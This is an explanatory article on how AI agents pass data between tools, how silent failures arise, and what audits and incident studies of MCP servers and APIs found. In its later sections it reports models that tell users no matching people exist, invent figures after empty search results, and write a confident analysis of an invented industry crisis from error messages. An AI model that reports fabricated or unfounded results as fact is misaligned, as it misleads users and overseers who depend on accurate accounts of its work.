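# Reliability failures when AI agents chain tools, and the runtime checks against them

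## How an agent passes data from one tool to the next

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with other software. It can request an operation, such as a web search, a database lookup or a payment, read the result, and then decide what to request next. Developers call each of these operations a tool. Many jobs need several tools in a row, with the result of one supplying the input of another, so the job depends on every handover. A result can be cut short, lack a field that the next tool needs, or be complete and correctly formatted but about the wrong thing. To catch these problems, developers write validators, which are programs that check a tool call or its result against stated rules while the agent is running.

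### The loop

The model itself executes nothing. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations, the model writes a structured request, and ordinary code carries the request out. That ordinary code is the harness. A round of the loop goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tool definitions. Each definition has a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the fields and types that the tool accepts.
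2. The model replies with a final answer or with a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and a set of arguments.
3. The harness runs the tool with those arguments.
4. The harness adds the tool result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
5. The model reads the longer conversation and writes another call, or finishes.

In these steps, the model has to carry data between tools, because nothing connects one tool's output directly to the next tool's input. When a lookup returns a number, the number goes into the conversation, and the model generates the argument for the next call anew from what it has read. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the result should typically be a string in whatever format the developer likes, which the model then interprets. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a shopping basket, in which one tool creates the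 basket and returns an identifier, a second tool adds items to it, and the model "is responsible for carrying" the identifier from one to the other.

Agents can probably copy data from one tool to the next reliably. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, some of them quite small, on chains of artificial tools where each argument was a number from the previous result. The models made 389 errors while their history was still correct, and every one was a wrong choice of tool, not a miscopied number. Interpreting what a copied number stands for is harder, and schemas help with it less than one might expect.

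### Schemas, and what the protocol asks for

Most tools exchange data as JSON, a text format built from pairs of names and values, and most schemas are written in a companion language, JSON Schema. *JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2020) defines three keywords that schemas rely on heavily. The keyword `type` restricts a value to a kind such as string, number or object, `enum` restricts it to a fixed list of values, and `required` lists the fields an object must contain.

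JSON Schema's *object* explains that a field named in a schema is optional unless `required` lists it, and that an object may contain extra fields unless the schema forbids them. An empty object therefore satisfies a schema that describes five fields but requires none.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for describing tools to agents and calling them. A server offers the tools, and a client on the agent's side calls them. Every tool definition has an `inputSchema` for its arguments. It may also have an `outputSchema` for its results, in which case the result carries the data in a field named `structuredContent`. MCP requires the server to return structured results that conform to the `outputSchema`, but only recommends that the client check them, so a client that skips the check can still reasonably be called compliant. If a tool has no `outputSchema`, there is no formal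 guarantee about its results.

A server that returns structured data should also repeat it as plain text for older clients. The schema covers only the structured copy, but a harness may well show the model the text.

MCP also gives the tool side two ways to report a failure explicitly. Protocol errors cover unknown tools and badly formed requests. For all other failures, such as an out-of-range date or a service that is down, the server returns an ordinary result with `isError` set to true, and the client should pass it to the model so the model can correct the call.

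### An order lookup and a refund

Suppose a shop gives a customer-service agent two tools. One of them, `get_order`, takes an order number and returns a result with this schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string" },
    "total": { "type": "number" },
    "currency": { "type": "string", "enum": ["usd", "eur"] }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "total", "currency"]
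}
```

The other, `refund_order`, takes an `order_id` and a numeric `amount`. Suppose a customer wants a refund for order A-1001, which cost $49.99. The shop counts money in cents, so the lookup returns a total of 4999, the model writes a refund call with the amount 4999, and the customer gets $49.99 back. Real payment services work in much the same way. For example, Stripe's *Create a refund* defines the amount as a positive integer in the currency's smallest unit.

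This handover can break in at least four ways.

| Breakage | What the lookup returns for A-1001 | Error? |
|---|---|---|
| None | `{"order_id": "A-1001", "total": 4999, "currency": "usd"}` | No |
| Truncated JSON | `{"order_id": "A-1001", "total": 49` | Yes, if code parses the result |
| Renamed field | `{"order_id": "A-1001", "order_total": 4999, "currency": "usd"}` | Yes, if code checks it against the schema above |
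| Cents read as dollars | The same as in the first row | No type error |
| Another order's total | `{"order_id": "A-1010", "total": 2950, "currency": "usd"}` | No schema error |

The truncated result is malformed JSON, so any JSON parser would reject it. But a harness that treats results as plain text doesn't parse them, so it forwards the fragment, which ends in what looks like a total of 49. MCP's message format doesn't prevent this, because a valid message can contain malformed text.

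When the field `total` is renamed `order_total`, the new result still passes validation if the schema doesn't list `total` as required, because `total` is then optional and the schema permits extra fields. Ordinary code that reads `total` then finds no value. A model may correctly treat `order_total` as the same field, or it may fill in a number from somewhere else. This kind of change is called schema drift, in which a tool's fields, types, defaults or meanings change after someone has built the agent or after the agent last read the definition. Clients can also keep old definitions for a while. In the MCP specification's example, the server allows them to keep a list of tools for 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes.

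The unit error can occur even when the lookup works correctly. Suppose the lookup returns a total of 4999 cents, but another team wrote the refund tool to take dollars. The number 4999 is valid in both tools, so every type check passes and the shop refunds $4,999. A type check would catch the opposite mistake, sending 49.99 to a tool that expects cents, provided that the tool accepted only integers. Wright and colleagues write in the JSON Schema specification that structural validation "alone may be insufficient" for an application to use some values correctly. JSON Schema has a `format` keyword for meanings such as dates and email addresses, but it has no format for money.

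The last breakage has two possible causes. The lookup may return the wrong record, perhaps from a faulty cache, or the agent may have correctly looked up both orders earlier in the conversation and then taken the total from the wrong one. Either way, the customer gets $29.50 and is $20.49 short. Both this case and the unit error are silent failures, in which a result looks successful but does not answer the request correctly, or at least not in the terms the next tool assumes.

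### The arithmetic of chains

Long chains multiply small risks. If a task needs $N$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$, and the steps are independent of each other, then

$$P(\text{all steps succeed}) = p^N.$$

If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, a five-step chain succeeds about 77% of the time ($0.95^5 \approx 0.77$). *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that at 99% per step, the chance of a run without errors falls below one half at 69 steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) fitted a similar curve to research-engineering tasks, with a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. Ord has since withdrawn the idea of a constant risk in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

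Of the formula's assumptions, independence fails most easily, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) shows with a coin example. An agent takes two steps that each succeed half the time, so multiplying the rates gives a success rate of one run in four. If both steps succeed exactly when the same coin flip lands heads, half of the runs succeed. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, none do. The step rates are identical in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which case we are in. Multiplying gives the exact success rate only if we measure each step's rate over the runs in which all the earlier steps succeeded.

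In practice the simple product can be badly wrong. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models in *APIFlow-Bench*, which uses synthetic web services and chains of up to 20 subtasks. The models passed 93% of individual subtasks and 74% of the 20-subtask chains, 33 percentage points more than the product of the matching subtask rates. However, the 74% excludes some chains that no model passed; including them lowers it to 61%. Successful runs on the 20-subtask chains also took a median of only 14 calls, fewer than one per subtask, so 20 was probably too large a value for $N$.

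Errors also tend to cluster. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which studies reasoning traces rather than tool calls, reports an error rate of 8.9% right after an error, against 3.1% after a correct step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the term "self-conditioning" for a model's earlier mistakes leading to more mistakes. Some of the clustering may arise because hard tasks produce many errors, even if one error doesn't cause the next. Clustering can help long chains succeed more often than the formula predicts because $p$ is an average over all runs, and when mistakes are concentrated in some runs, more of the others are error-free.

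Noorain and colleagues tested how earlier mistakes affect later calls by scoring each call twice, once after a correct history and once after whatever the model had actually done. In six-step chains, one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, got 57% of its calls right with a correct history and 18% with its own. However, the scoring counted every call after a wrong turn as wrong, because the model could no longer work out the right value. When the researchers gave credit for correctly using the value the model had, wrong history reduced accuracy by only about 15% in that model and 32% in another, with wide margins of error. Much of the damage came from correct steps applied to bad data, similar to an otherwise correct refund call that uses another order's total.

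The four breakages differ in how easily the agent can recover from them, but the formula also assumes that any single error ruins the run. An explicit error gives the agent a chance to try again. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude retries an invalid call two or three times before apologising to the user. If something catches the truncated result, the agent may need only one more lookup, but nobody has a reason to retry a $4,999 refund that the tool has reported as successful. For a chain like this one, the number of steps that can fail silently probably matters more than the total number of steps.

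### Where a validator can stand

Before the call, code can check the model's arguments against the `inputSchema`. OpenAI's strict mode makes the model's calls follow the schema as they are generated. Code can also check business rules before the call, and the tool can enforce them itself. Stripe, for example, returns an error if a refund exceeds what is left on the charge. Such a rule would stop the refund of $4,999 on a $49.99 order, but it would allow one of $29.50. Relying on every tool to do this is risky, because *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) found that real tools frequently fail to enforce the input requirements in their own documentation.

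After the tool returns a result, the harness can parse the text and check it against the `outputSchema`, which catches the truncated result and the renamed field. It can also compare the order number in the result with the one in the request, which catches a lookup that returns the wrong record. Checking against a fixed schema can't catch that error because it examines only the result.

If the agent has two correct results and takes the total from the wrong one, checking either result alone won't reveal the error. A validator between the two tools has to establish which record the amount came from and whether that record belongs to the order in the refund call. To catch the unit error, it also needs to know that one field holds cents and the other dollars, which requires labels for what each field means, called field roles, as well as types. A cruder solution is to have code pass the data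 instead of the model. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the code already knows, and gives the example of a refund tool with no parameters, where the code supplies the order number. The shop could supply the amount the same way, but the agent could then no longer decide on a partial refund.

A last check can compare the agent's final answer with the tool results it is based on. In Wan and colleagues' benchmark, 77% of the failing runs left the system in the correct final state and failed only in delivering the answer. This figure again excludes the chains that no model passed. The grader failed answers that gave the number within prose instead of on its own, so not all of these runs would have misled a user. In the refund example, this check can stop the agent from telling the customer that $49.99 is on its way when the tool has sent $29.50, but it comes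 too late to change the payment.

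## Audits of published interfaces and live services

A validator can check a tool's results only against written rules. To learn how often such rules exist, some researchers have read tool definitions and source code. Others have tested how live services respond to requests that break a rule. All of them covered a small part of what is available. For comparison, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, collected 124,267 MCP servers from 17 online marketplaces and extracted more than 1.3 million tool definitions from their code.

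### What tools declare about their results

Most MCP tools don't declare the structure of their results. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, connected to 100 servers that ranked highly on GitHub and listed their 1,856 tools. Every tool had an `inputSchema`, but only 234 (13%) had an `outputSchema`. Without an output schema, the renamed field in the refund example would go undetected unless the shop's developers had written their own check.

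Many servers also send their data only as text. *Structured Content vs Content*, a June 2026 survey of the source code of 22 popular servers, found that 18 do this and only three send structured content. Eight of the 18 put JSON in the text, so a harness can still parse it, but the other ten mostly turn the data into prose or Markdown. Stripe's server, which a shop like the one in the example might use, forwards JSON as text and drops the schema that came with it. Supabase's developers write an output schema for every database tool, but a shared library removes it before it reaches any client.

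Badly formed input schemas seem to be rare. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from the official MCP registry and tried to start each one. The 195 that ran offered 2,766 tools, none of which had a fatal schema error such as a missing schema or an invalid type. But a valid schema may still define a field only as a string when the service accepts just a few particular words.

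Servers also often fail to flag their errors. For Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, researchers launched 1,470 MCP servers in 2025 and used GPT-4.1 to plan test calls and grade the results. Of 5,983 results without an error flag, GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 (59%) described an error in their text. A harness that checks only `isError` would treat all of these as successes, although a model that reads the text might notice the errors. Some messages were also unhelpful, such as one search tool's "error: job". The share in normal use is probably much lower than 59%, because many servers need a login that the testers didn't have.

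### What the official MCP libraries accept

Many developers build MCP servers with official software development kits (SDKs), libraries that parse and check the protocol's messages. In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the Python and TypeScript SDKs enforce MCP's own schema. Their program lists each constraint in the schema and looks for a matching check in the SDK. If it finds none, it builds a message that breaks the constraint and passes it to the SDK. The gap is confirmed if the SDK accepts the message.

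They confirmed 13 gaps in the Python kit and 19 in the TypeScript kit. Of these 32 gaps, 27 were missing schema checks, and the other five concerned rules of behaviour that the specification states in prose. For example, the schema limits the `costPriority` field to numbers from 0 to 1, but the Python kit accepted 1001. In another case, the kit fills in a default when the sender omits a field that the schema requires. That sort of gap could do harm in a chain of tools, because any later check will find the field present.

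Most of the missing checks were less alarming, and 19 of the 27 concerned the format of web addresses and similar identifiers. Sun and colleagues sent two malformed addresses to 32 public servers during the opening exchange, and all 32 accepted both. They also requested a resource with a malformed address. Of the 21 servers that supported this request, 15 rejected it, five looked for the resource and found nothing, and one accepted it. Some developers had evidently added checks that the kit lacked.

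Both kits had passed MCP's official conformance tests because those tests mainly send valid messages. However, all of these gaps are in the protocol's own fields, so we can't infer from them how often an order lookup returns a `total` that violates the lookup's own schema.

### One people search, four result counts

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed audit of silent failures in commercial services. They reached the services through Monid, a company that gives customers one account for many vendors' data services. All four authors disclose that they are affiliated with Monid.

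One audit examined tool inputs, because a service that misinterprets an input can return a well-formed answer to a different question. Its main example is a service for finding people by job. The auditors sent this service four requests that differed only in how two parameters were expressed, the person's seniority and the size of the employer.

| `seniority` | `employees_range` | Results |
|---|---|---:|
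| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | left out | 160,884 |

All four responses had HTTP status 200, which indicates success, and no error message. The first request asks for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. It is correct because it puts a comma between the two numbers, as the service expects.

The second request uses a reasonable synonym that the service doesn't support. An agent that trusts the result will conclude that no company of this size has a vice president.

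The third request has a hyphen in place of the comma. It returns 160,884 results, exactly as many as the same request without a range, so the service must have ignored the range. About 82% of those results are outside the requested range. This is probably the more dangerous of the two failures, because an agent might question a count of zero but has little reason to question 160,884.

### Rules in the schema and rules in prose

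The service's schema declared `seniority` only as a string, so any validator would accept `vice_president`. To find out how common this is, Li and colleagues ran a program over the 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public documents written in OpenAPI, a standard format for describing web services. Only 7.5% had a fixed list of allowed values, and only 15.2% had any constraint beyond a data type, such as a format or a numeric limit.

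Some of the other 85% are not defective, because many parameters, such as a person's name or a search phrase, have no fixed list of values to declare. In 40.1% of the documents, the schema omitted at least one constraint that the prose stated, which is stronger evidence of defects.

The problem is much rarer when counted per parameter. The program found allowed values listed only in prose for 0.3% of parameters in the public documents and 2.4% of those on Monid. One possible reason for the difference is that developers often generate public documents from source code, which copies the allowed values automatically, whereas people tend to write descriptions for agents by hand. If so, the public documents understate how common the problem is among tools for agents.

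The researchers then tested live services by calling them with a valid value for each parameter, with an altered value, and without the parameter. They compared how many results each call returned and which five came first.

| Response to the altered value | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The call fails with an error | Explicit error |
| Same results as with the valid value | The service understood it |
| No results, although the valid value gives some | Silent failure (empty) |
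| Same results as with the parameter left out | Silent failure (ignored) |
| Any other results | Silent failure (reinterpreted) |

A program generated the altered values using fixed rules that imitate what a language model might write, including synonyms, plurals, different separators and misspelt parameter names. The test works only if the valid value changes the results, so the researchers excluded the 42 of 135 parameters for which it didn't. Some of those services may ignore the parameter whatever its value, so the exclusion can only make silent failures look rarer.

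The audit scored 219 altered values across 71 parameters and 27 vendors. Excluding the values that the services interpreted correctly, all 111 values whose constraint was in the schema produced an explicit error, while 44 of the 61 whose constraint was only in prose produced a silent failure.

This contrast is less surprising than it looks, because 110 of the 111 errors came from Monid's own validator, which exists to catch schema violations, and the vendors never received those requests. Vendors often don't reject the bad values that get past the validator, which is the more informative result. Monid's validator also gave much better error messages, naming the parameter and listing its legal values. The vendors' rejections all read "Invalid input: HTTP 400", which doesn't tell an agent what to correct.

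The 44 failures are also not independent, because several altered values often tested the same parameter. Three vendors account for 35 of the 64 silent failures in the paper's breakdown by vendor, which seems to predate some exclusions. The result also makes a validator like Monid's look useful, which is convenient for Monid. However, the researchers released a record of every call, and anyone can repeat the count of public documents.

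### Twelve models use the same services

Altered values matter only if agents actually send them. Li and colleagues gave twelve models from eight families ordinary requests, such as finding information security staff at US companies, and ran the resulting calls on the live people-search service. One of its parameters, `department`, accepts at least 18 terms. The description gives only one of them, as an example, so the definition looks roughly like this:

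```json
"department": {
  "type": "string",
  "description": "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'."
}
```

The models failed to use the accepted terms in all 88 attempts. They wrote values such as `security` and `engineering`, for which the service returns nothing. Its accepted term for security staff is `it`. The models could evidently follow a list when they had one, since they missed in only 9 of 178 attempts for two other parameters whose descriptions listed the accepted values more fully.

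The fix is to move the allowed values into the schema (most of them are left out here):

```json
"department": {
  "type": "string",
  "description": "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'.",
  "enum": ["executive", "hr", "it", "legal", "marketing"]
}
```

With the full list in place, misses fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. The list guides what the model writes and lets a validator reject whatever is still wrong. Nearly all of the improvement here came from guiding the model, since only 3 of 395 calls across all three parameters used a value outside the list.

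A value that the interface accepts can still be wrong. One task asked for engineers, but the list of accepted values, which the researchers recovered by trial and error, has no obvious term for them. A model that must choose from this list may pick the closest department and get plausible rows about the wrong people.

A similar failure occurred on a car-sales service, whose description said that a car's condition could be "used or new", although the service also accepts `cpo` for certified pre-owned cars. When the researchers asked for certified pre-owned cars, all 23 calls specified `used` instead, and the service returned 21 plausible but wrong results. The three-call test can't detect this failure because the service answered the request it received. Listing `cpo` in the schema fixed the problem.

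Poor documentation of a parameter is dangerous only when a model can neither look up nor guess the valid values. A third service documented no values for its language parameter, but the models correctly wrote `en` or `fr` because these codes are a public standard.

The researchers also let the models continue after the first response, for up to four turns, and had another model classify the final answers. Of 192 such runs, 94 ended with zero results. In these 94 runs:

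- The models retried with a different value in 11 runs, and none of the retries recovered the right results. In one, a model tried `information_security`, `security` and `cybersecurity` in turn, but never `it`.
- They told the user that no such people exist in 41% of runs, and in 28% they did so without any caveat. One answer was "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies."
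- They invented a figure in 12% of runs.

Most answers included some caveat, so the models didn't simply treat the empty result as correct. But a caveat doesn't help the user much, because the user has even less information about what went wrong than the model does.

The test was in some ways easier than real use, since the researchers showed the models only the three parameters that mattered out of the service's twenty. They did this because, when they showed all twenty, every call from two of the models included values those models could not have known.

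### Research databases that ignore filters

Free public services fail in similar ways. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) surveyed 15 application programming interfaces (APIs) that researchers use to search for things such as genes, proteins and papers. They deliberately made plausible mistakes, and 11 of the 15 APIs returned a wrong or incomplete result, with no error, for at least one mistake.

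| Mistake in the request | What the API silently does | APIs affected |
|---|---|---:|
| A wrong name for a filter | Ignores the filter | 10 of 15 |
| A typo in a filter's value | Ignores the filter | 3 of 14 |
| Too many records requested per page | Returns fewer records | 6 of 14 |

The first mistake can greatly inflate counts. ChEMBL, a database of molecules, returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, which is 691 times the correct number. A gene database returned 37,885 instead of 1,567 when the request used `organism=human` rather than putting `human[orgn]` in the search text. Smaller errors may be worse in practice because they are harder to spot. A mistyped date on iNaturalist, a site for recording wildlife, inflated counts by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.5.

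The typo also shows the limits of checking parameter names. A validator with a list of the API's parameters would reject a misnamed filter but accept a valid name with a bad value. The shortened page is a milder problem that does harm only if the agent mistakes it for the complete list.

These faults all start with a mistake in the request. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for information that goes missing even when the request is correct. They audited ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. Each tool is a wrapper, code that calls a database's API and passes on the result, so either the wrapper or the API can lose data.

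An AI agent read the documentation and code and proposed possible failures. The researchers then ran test queries and checked the outcomes by hand. They confirmed 91 failures in 198 test cases across 15 databases and similar resources. They traced 52 failures to the APIs, 25 to the wrappers, and comparatively few to the agent's reading of the results. Missing data or fields were the most common type of failure.

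For instance, the wrapper for a database of bacterial and viral genomes removes the scores that show how good each genome's data is, so an agent could build on poor-quality data without knowing it. Another database, Expression Atlas, returns measurements of gene activity without their unit, much like a `total` that could be in cents or dollars. A third, ChIP-Atlas, reports a statistical score on a logarithmic scale, where 500 means $10^{-50}$, but the agent read the score as an ordinary count.

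Singh and colleagues tested only cases where they already suspected a problem, so the 91 confirmed cases don't mean that 46% of calls to these tools fail. They warn against treating the proportions as typical. They also define failure broadly, including functions that a database offers on its website but not through its API. An agent that tells the user it can't perform such a function has not failed silently.

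### From hazards to failure rates

Few of these samples are random. Shi and colleagues chose servers by popularity, and Li and colleagues tested only services on Monid that read data and cost no more than two cents a call. To estimate how much such choices matter, Afsar compared 400 randomly drawn servers with a hand-picked set. Only 49% of the random servers started and completed the opening exchange, compared with 67% of the hand-picked ones. Among tools on the random servers, 59% lacked the optional labels that indicate to an agent whether a call is safe, compared with 42% in the hand-picked set. The hand-picked set had only 24 servers, so part of the gap could be due to chance.

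A random sample of servers still wouldn't give the failure rate in use, because it counts a server that nobody calls as much as one that handles millions of requests. Even for a single parameter, the rate depends on what agents send:

$$P(\text{silent failure}) = P(\text{bad value}) \times P(\text{no error} \mid \text{bad value}).$$

Audits with made-up mistakes measure how often a bad value (one the service doesn't understand) causes a silent failure, but not how often agents send one. For constraints that existed only in prose, Li and colleagues found silent failures in 44 out of 61 cases, or 72%. At that rate, about 0.7% of calls would fail silently if agents sent a bad value in one call out of a hundred, and 36% would if they sent one in every second call.

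The first term can vary widely. For the three people-search parameters, the models missed the accepted values about 5% of the time when the description listed them and every time when it gave one example. Documentation matters similarly for the research databases. Most of them ignore misnamed filters, but agents with correct documentation and no guard still answered 92% of Dip and colleagues' counting questions correctly.

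## Fault reports and incident histories

Audits can uncover faults that no user has encountered. Researchers have studied bug reports on GitHub, where many developers of MCP servers publish their code, to learn which faults occur in practice. One operator has also published a detailed account of 22 incidents in a single agent system.

### Failures in 57,240 GitHub threads

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, made the broadest count, to get a realistic mix of faults for an experiment on agents. In September 2025 they took 1,774 public repositories of MCP servers from two online directories and downloaded up to 200 recent issues (bug reports, questions or requests) and pull requests (proposed code changes) from each. They joined related items and comments into threads, then filtered these by keyword, topic and language, which left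 57,240 threads.

GPT-4o assigned each thread to one of six failure modes, to "uncertain" or to "non-failure", at a total cost of about $800. It classified 14,829 threads as failures, including those marked "uncertain".

| Failure mode | What the tool returns | Threads | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Explicit error | An error message instead of a result | 10,393 | 70.1% |
| Incorrect output | A valid structure with wrong content | 1,939 | 13.1% |
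| Silent drop | Nothing at all | 1,217 | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | A result that breaks its schema or has the wrong types | 584 | 3.9% |
| Delayed response | A result that arrives too late | 233 | 1.6% |
| Minor mistake | A valid structure with a small error | 202 | 1.4% |
| Uncertain | Unclear from the thread | 261 | 1.8% |

A harness can easily detect a silent drop with a time limit. Incorrect outputs and minor mistakes are harder to detect, and together they account for 2,141 threads, or 14%, nearly four times as many as invalid outputs. So even if every tool declared an output schema, checking results against it would mostly catch the invalid outputs.

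Two senior researchers independently labelled 117 threads to check GPT-4o's classification. Agreement on the failure mode was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This figure seems to measure how well the two researchers agreed rather than how often GPT-4o was right. The sample included at most five threads from each combination of failure mode and duration. That is a sensible way to test rare categories, but it means the researchers checked only five of the 42,411 threads that GPT-4o had classified as non-failures. If 2% of those threads described failures, the count is missing about 850, more than the total number of invalid outputs.

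### Which faults people report

GPT-4o also judged how long each fault lasted. Among the 13,824 threads where both the failure mode and the duration were clear, 91% described permanent faults, which recur on every call until someone fixes them. Another 8% described faults that come and go, and fewer than 1% described faults that appear once and disappear.

Networks often time out and services often become overloaded, so the small share of temporary tool failures is probably due to people rarely reporting them. Someone whose call fails once and then works has little reason to write a bug report, and a maintainer who can't reproduce the fault can't do much with one. Iannillo and colleagues accept this and describe their distribution as a stress test, not an estimate of failure rates in operation. They add that its shape is consistent with an earlier study of software faults on NASA missions,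 but the comparable share there was only 61%.

Silent failures go unreported for a different reason. Someone has to notice a failure before reporting it. When an agent in Li and colleagues' tests told a user that no US company employs engineers, a user who believed it would have had nothing to report. The threads contain about five explicit errors for every silent failure. If people are five times as likely to report an explicit error as a silent one, the two are equally common in practice. If they are fifty times as likely, silent failures are ten times as common. We can't determine from the threads which estimate is closer to the truth.

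### Two taxonomies of server faults

Two groups of researchers classified smaller sets of reports by hand. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, searched GitHub for projects that use MCP's Python SDK and kept 279 that were reasonably popular and did provide an MCP server. A model picked out the bug reports among the closed issues and discarded those that the maintainers had closed as stale, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. The researchers grouped the remaining 3,282 by topic, selected the 407 that concerned MCP, and labelled them by hand. They assigned 419 labels in total because some issues received more than one.

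*A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) started from the same 1,774 repositories as Iannillo and colleagues. Four researchers worked on both studies, so the two are not independent. Owotogbe and colleagues chose the 200 repositories with the most fault reports, in any programming language, and searched those reports for 31 terms related to MCP. Two researchers read the 2,016 matching threads and kept 833 that described faults in a running server.

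Taraghi and colleagues sort faults mainly by where a developer would fix them, while Owotogbe and colleagues do so by the part of MCP affected, so their categories only roughly correspond.

| | Taraghi and colleagues | Owotogbe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reports classified | 407 issues (419 labels) | 833 threads |
| Response handling | 18 labels | Part of the "Tool" category (192 threads) |
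| Schema mismatch | 14 labels for arguments; 7 of the 18 above for results | "Data and Schema" category (147 threads) |
| False success | 5 labels | Part of the "Tool" category |

Seven of the 18 response-handling labels concern results with the wrong field names, structure or types, and another seven concern results that are too large. A very large result can exceed what the model can read at once, even if every field is correct. The other four labels cover poor error reporting and one security problem.

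Owotogbe and colleagues give several examples of data that breaks a schema or an unstated assumption:

- A note-taking server returned a result that lacked required fields and had a badly formatted date. The call failed with the message "Structured content does not match the tool's output schema", so in this case a check turned malformed output into an explicit error.
- A server for computational notebooks returned a piece of source code as a list of single characters. This was valid JSON but hard to use.
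- A language model service returned `null` as its content. The interface permitted this, but the program that read the result assumed it would always be text, and failed.

False success is the most worrying of these categories for a chain of tools. Taraghi and colleagues use the term for operations that a tool logs as successful but that don't have the intended effect. In the shop example, a refund tool would report success without moving any money. Owotogbe and colleagues similarly found servers that returned a success response after the underlying tool had failed.

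Both taxonomies understate how common silent failures are, because some are filed under other categories. For instance, the note-taking server returned matching notes for a path that contained `part-of`, but returned nothing when the same path was written with an underscore, although the notes existed. Owotogbe and colleagues file this under the identification of resources because it was caused by a mismatch between two ways of writing an address.

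Response handling accounts for only 4% of Taraghi and colleagues' labels, while data and schema faults alone make up 18% of Owotogbe and colleagues' threads. Much of this gap probably comes from what each group counted. More than half of Taraghi and colleagues' labels concern the server's environment or its connection to the application that uses it, while Owotogbe and colleagues excluded 489 threads about build and environment errors. Faults that keep a server from starting can't mislead an agent.

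Both groups also surveyed developers and got similar results. Two thirds of those who answered Taraghi and colleagues' question on response handling had met such faults, a higher share than for any other type. In Owotogbe and colleagues' survey, 67% had met faults in passing on a tool's result, second only to faults in running the tool (73%). Compared with the 4% of labels, these shares suggest that developers often see bad results without filing a public report. However, the share of developers who have met a fault is weak evidence of how often it occurs, and few people replied. Taraghi and colleagues received 41 valid responses after collecting more than 10,000 email addresses, and Owotogbe and colleagues received 55 from about 1,200 invitations.

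### Eight weeks of one agent system

Bug reports rarely state how long a fault went unnoticed or what the agent eventually told its user. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) records both for a personal assistant that Wu built and operates. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, calls models from eight providers, and sends answers and digests through messaging apps. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while every automated indicator showed it was healthy.

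Wu calls all of these silent failures, meaning any failure whose error never reaches a person in a form they can act on. The term covers more than tool results that wrongly look successful; it also includes, for example, a job that never runs. Wu divides the incidents into five classes by how the error went unnoticed.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Platform quirks | 1 | A text-processing program on the Mac stopped at an invalid character and took a monitoring script down with it |
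| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A program found fields by counting lines in a model's output, so one omitted line shifted every later field |
| Lost or diluted errors | 5 | An error message passed through three programs and arrived without its cause |
| Fabrication | 4 | A model turned error messages into an industry analysis |
| Skipped steps and blind diagnostics | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

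The diluted error shows how an explicit error can become useless further down a chain. A model provider refused a request and explained that the account had used up its free quota. The next program wrapped this response in a general error, another dropped the body of the message, and the user saw only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". Digests failed for two days before anyone found the cause.

The incidents stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent had written "task complete" in a file that the system reserves for control instructions. This made the model answer every message with a fixed code, which another program removed before delivery, so the user received no replies. In the 60-day case, the operating system blocked a program that backed up data to an external disk, along with the diagnostic programs that Wu used to investigate. The diagnostic programs returned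 empty output, which the system recorded as normal. Similarly, an agent that gets zero results from a search can't tell from that result alone whether there was nothing to find or the search failed.

A person reading the assistant's output discovered roughly 70% of the failures, often because a digest looked shallow or hadn't arrived. The system's 4,286 unit tests discovered almost none, partly because a fault that a test catches never becomes a silent incident. Wu notes that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator. With a less attentive one, some of these failures would presumably have lasted longer.

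### How an error message became an industry analysis

The incident that gives Wu's paper its title began in a job that runs every night. The job makes a series of model calls to extract interesting points, which Wu calls signals, from about 290 notes. A final model call then looks for connections between the signals and writes a digest for the user. One night it went wrong as follows:

1. A text collected from the web contained a broken character, one half of a two-part Unicode code. The program that was writing a request as JSON crashed when it reached this character, which left the request truncated.
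2. The program that forwards requests to the model providers rejected the truncated request with an HTTP 400 error. Up to this point, the failure was explicit.
3. The extraction step logged the error by printing it to standard output, the channel that it also used to return its signals.
4. The script that had called this step saved everything on that channel, so the cache of signals filled up with lines such as `HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON`.
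5. The final model call received these lines as if they were signals, with an instruction to find connections across topics. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", about the company that hosts many open AI models. It had invented the crisis.
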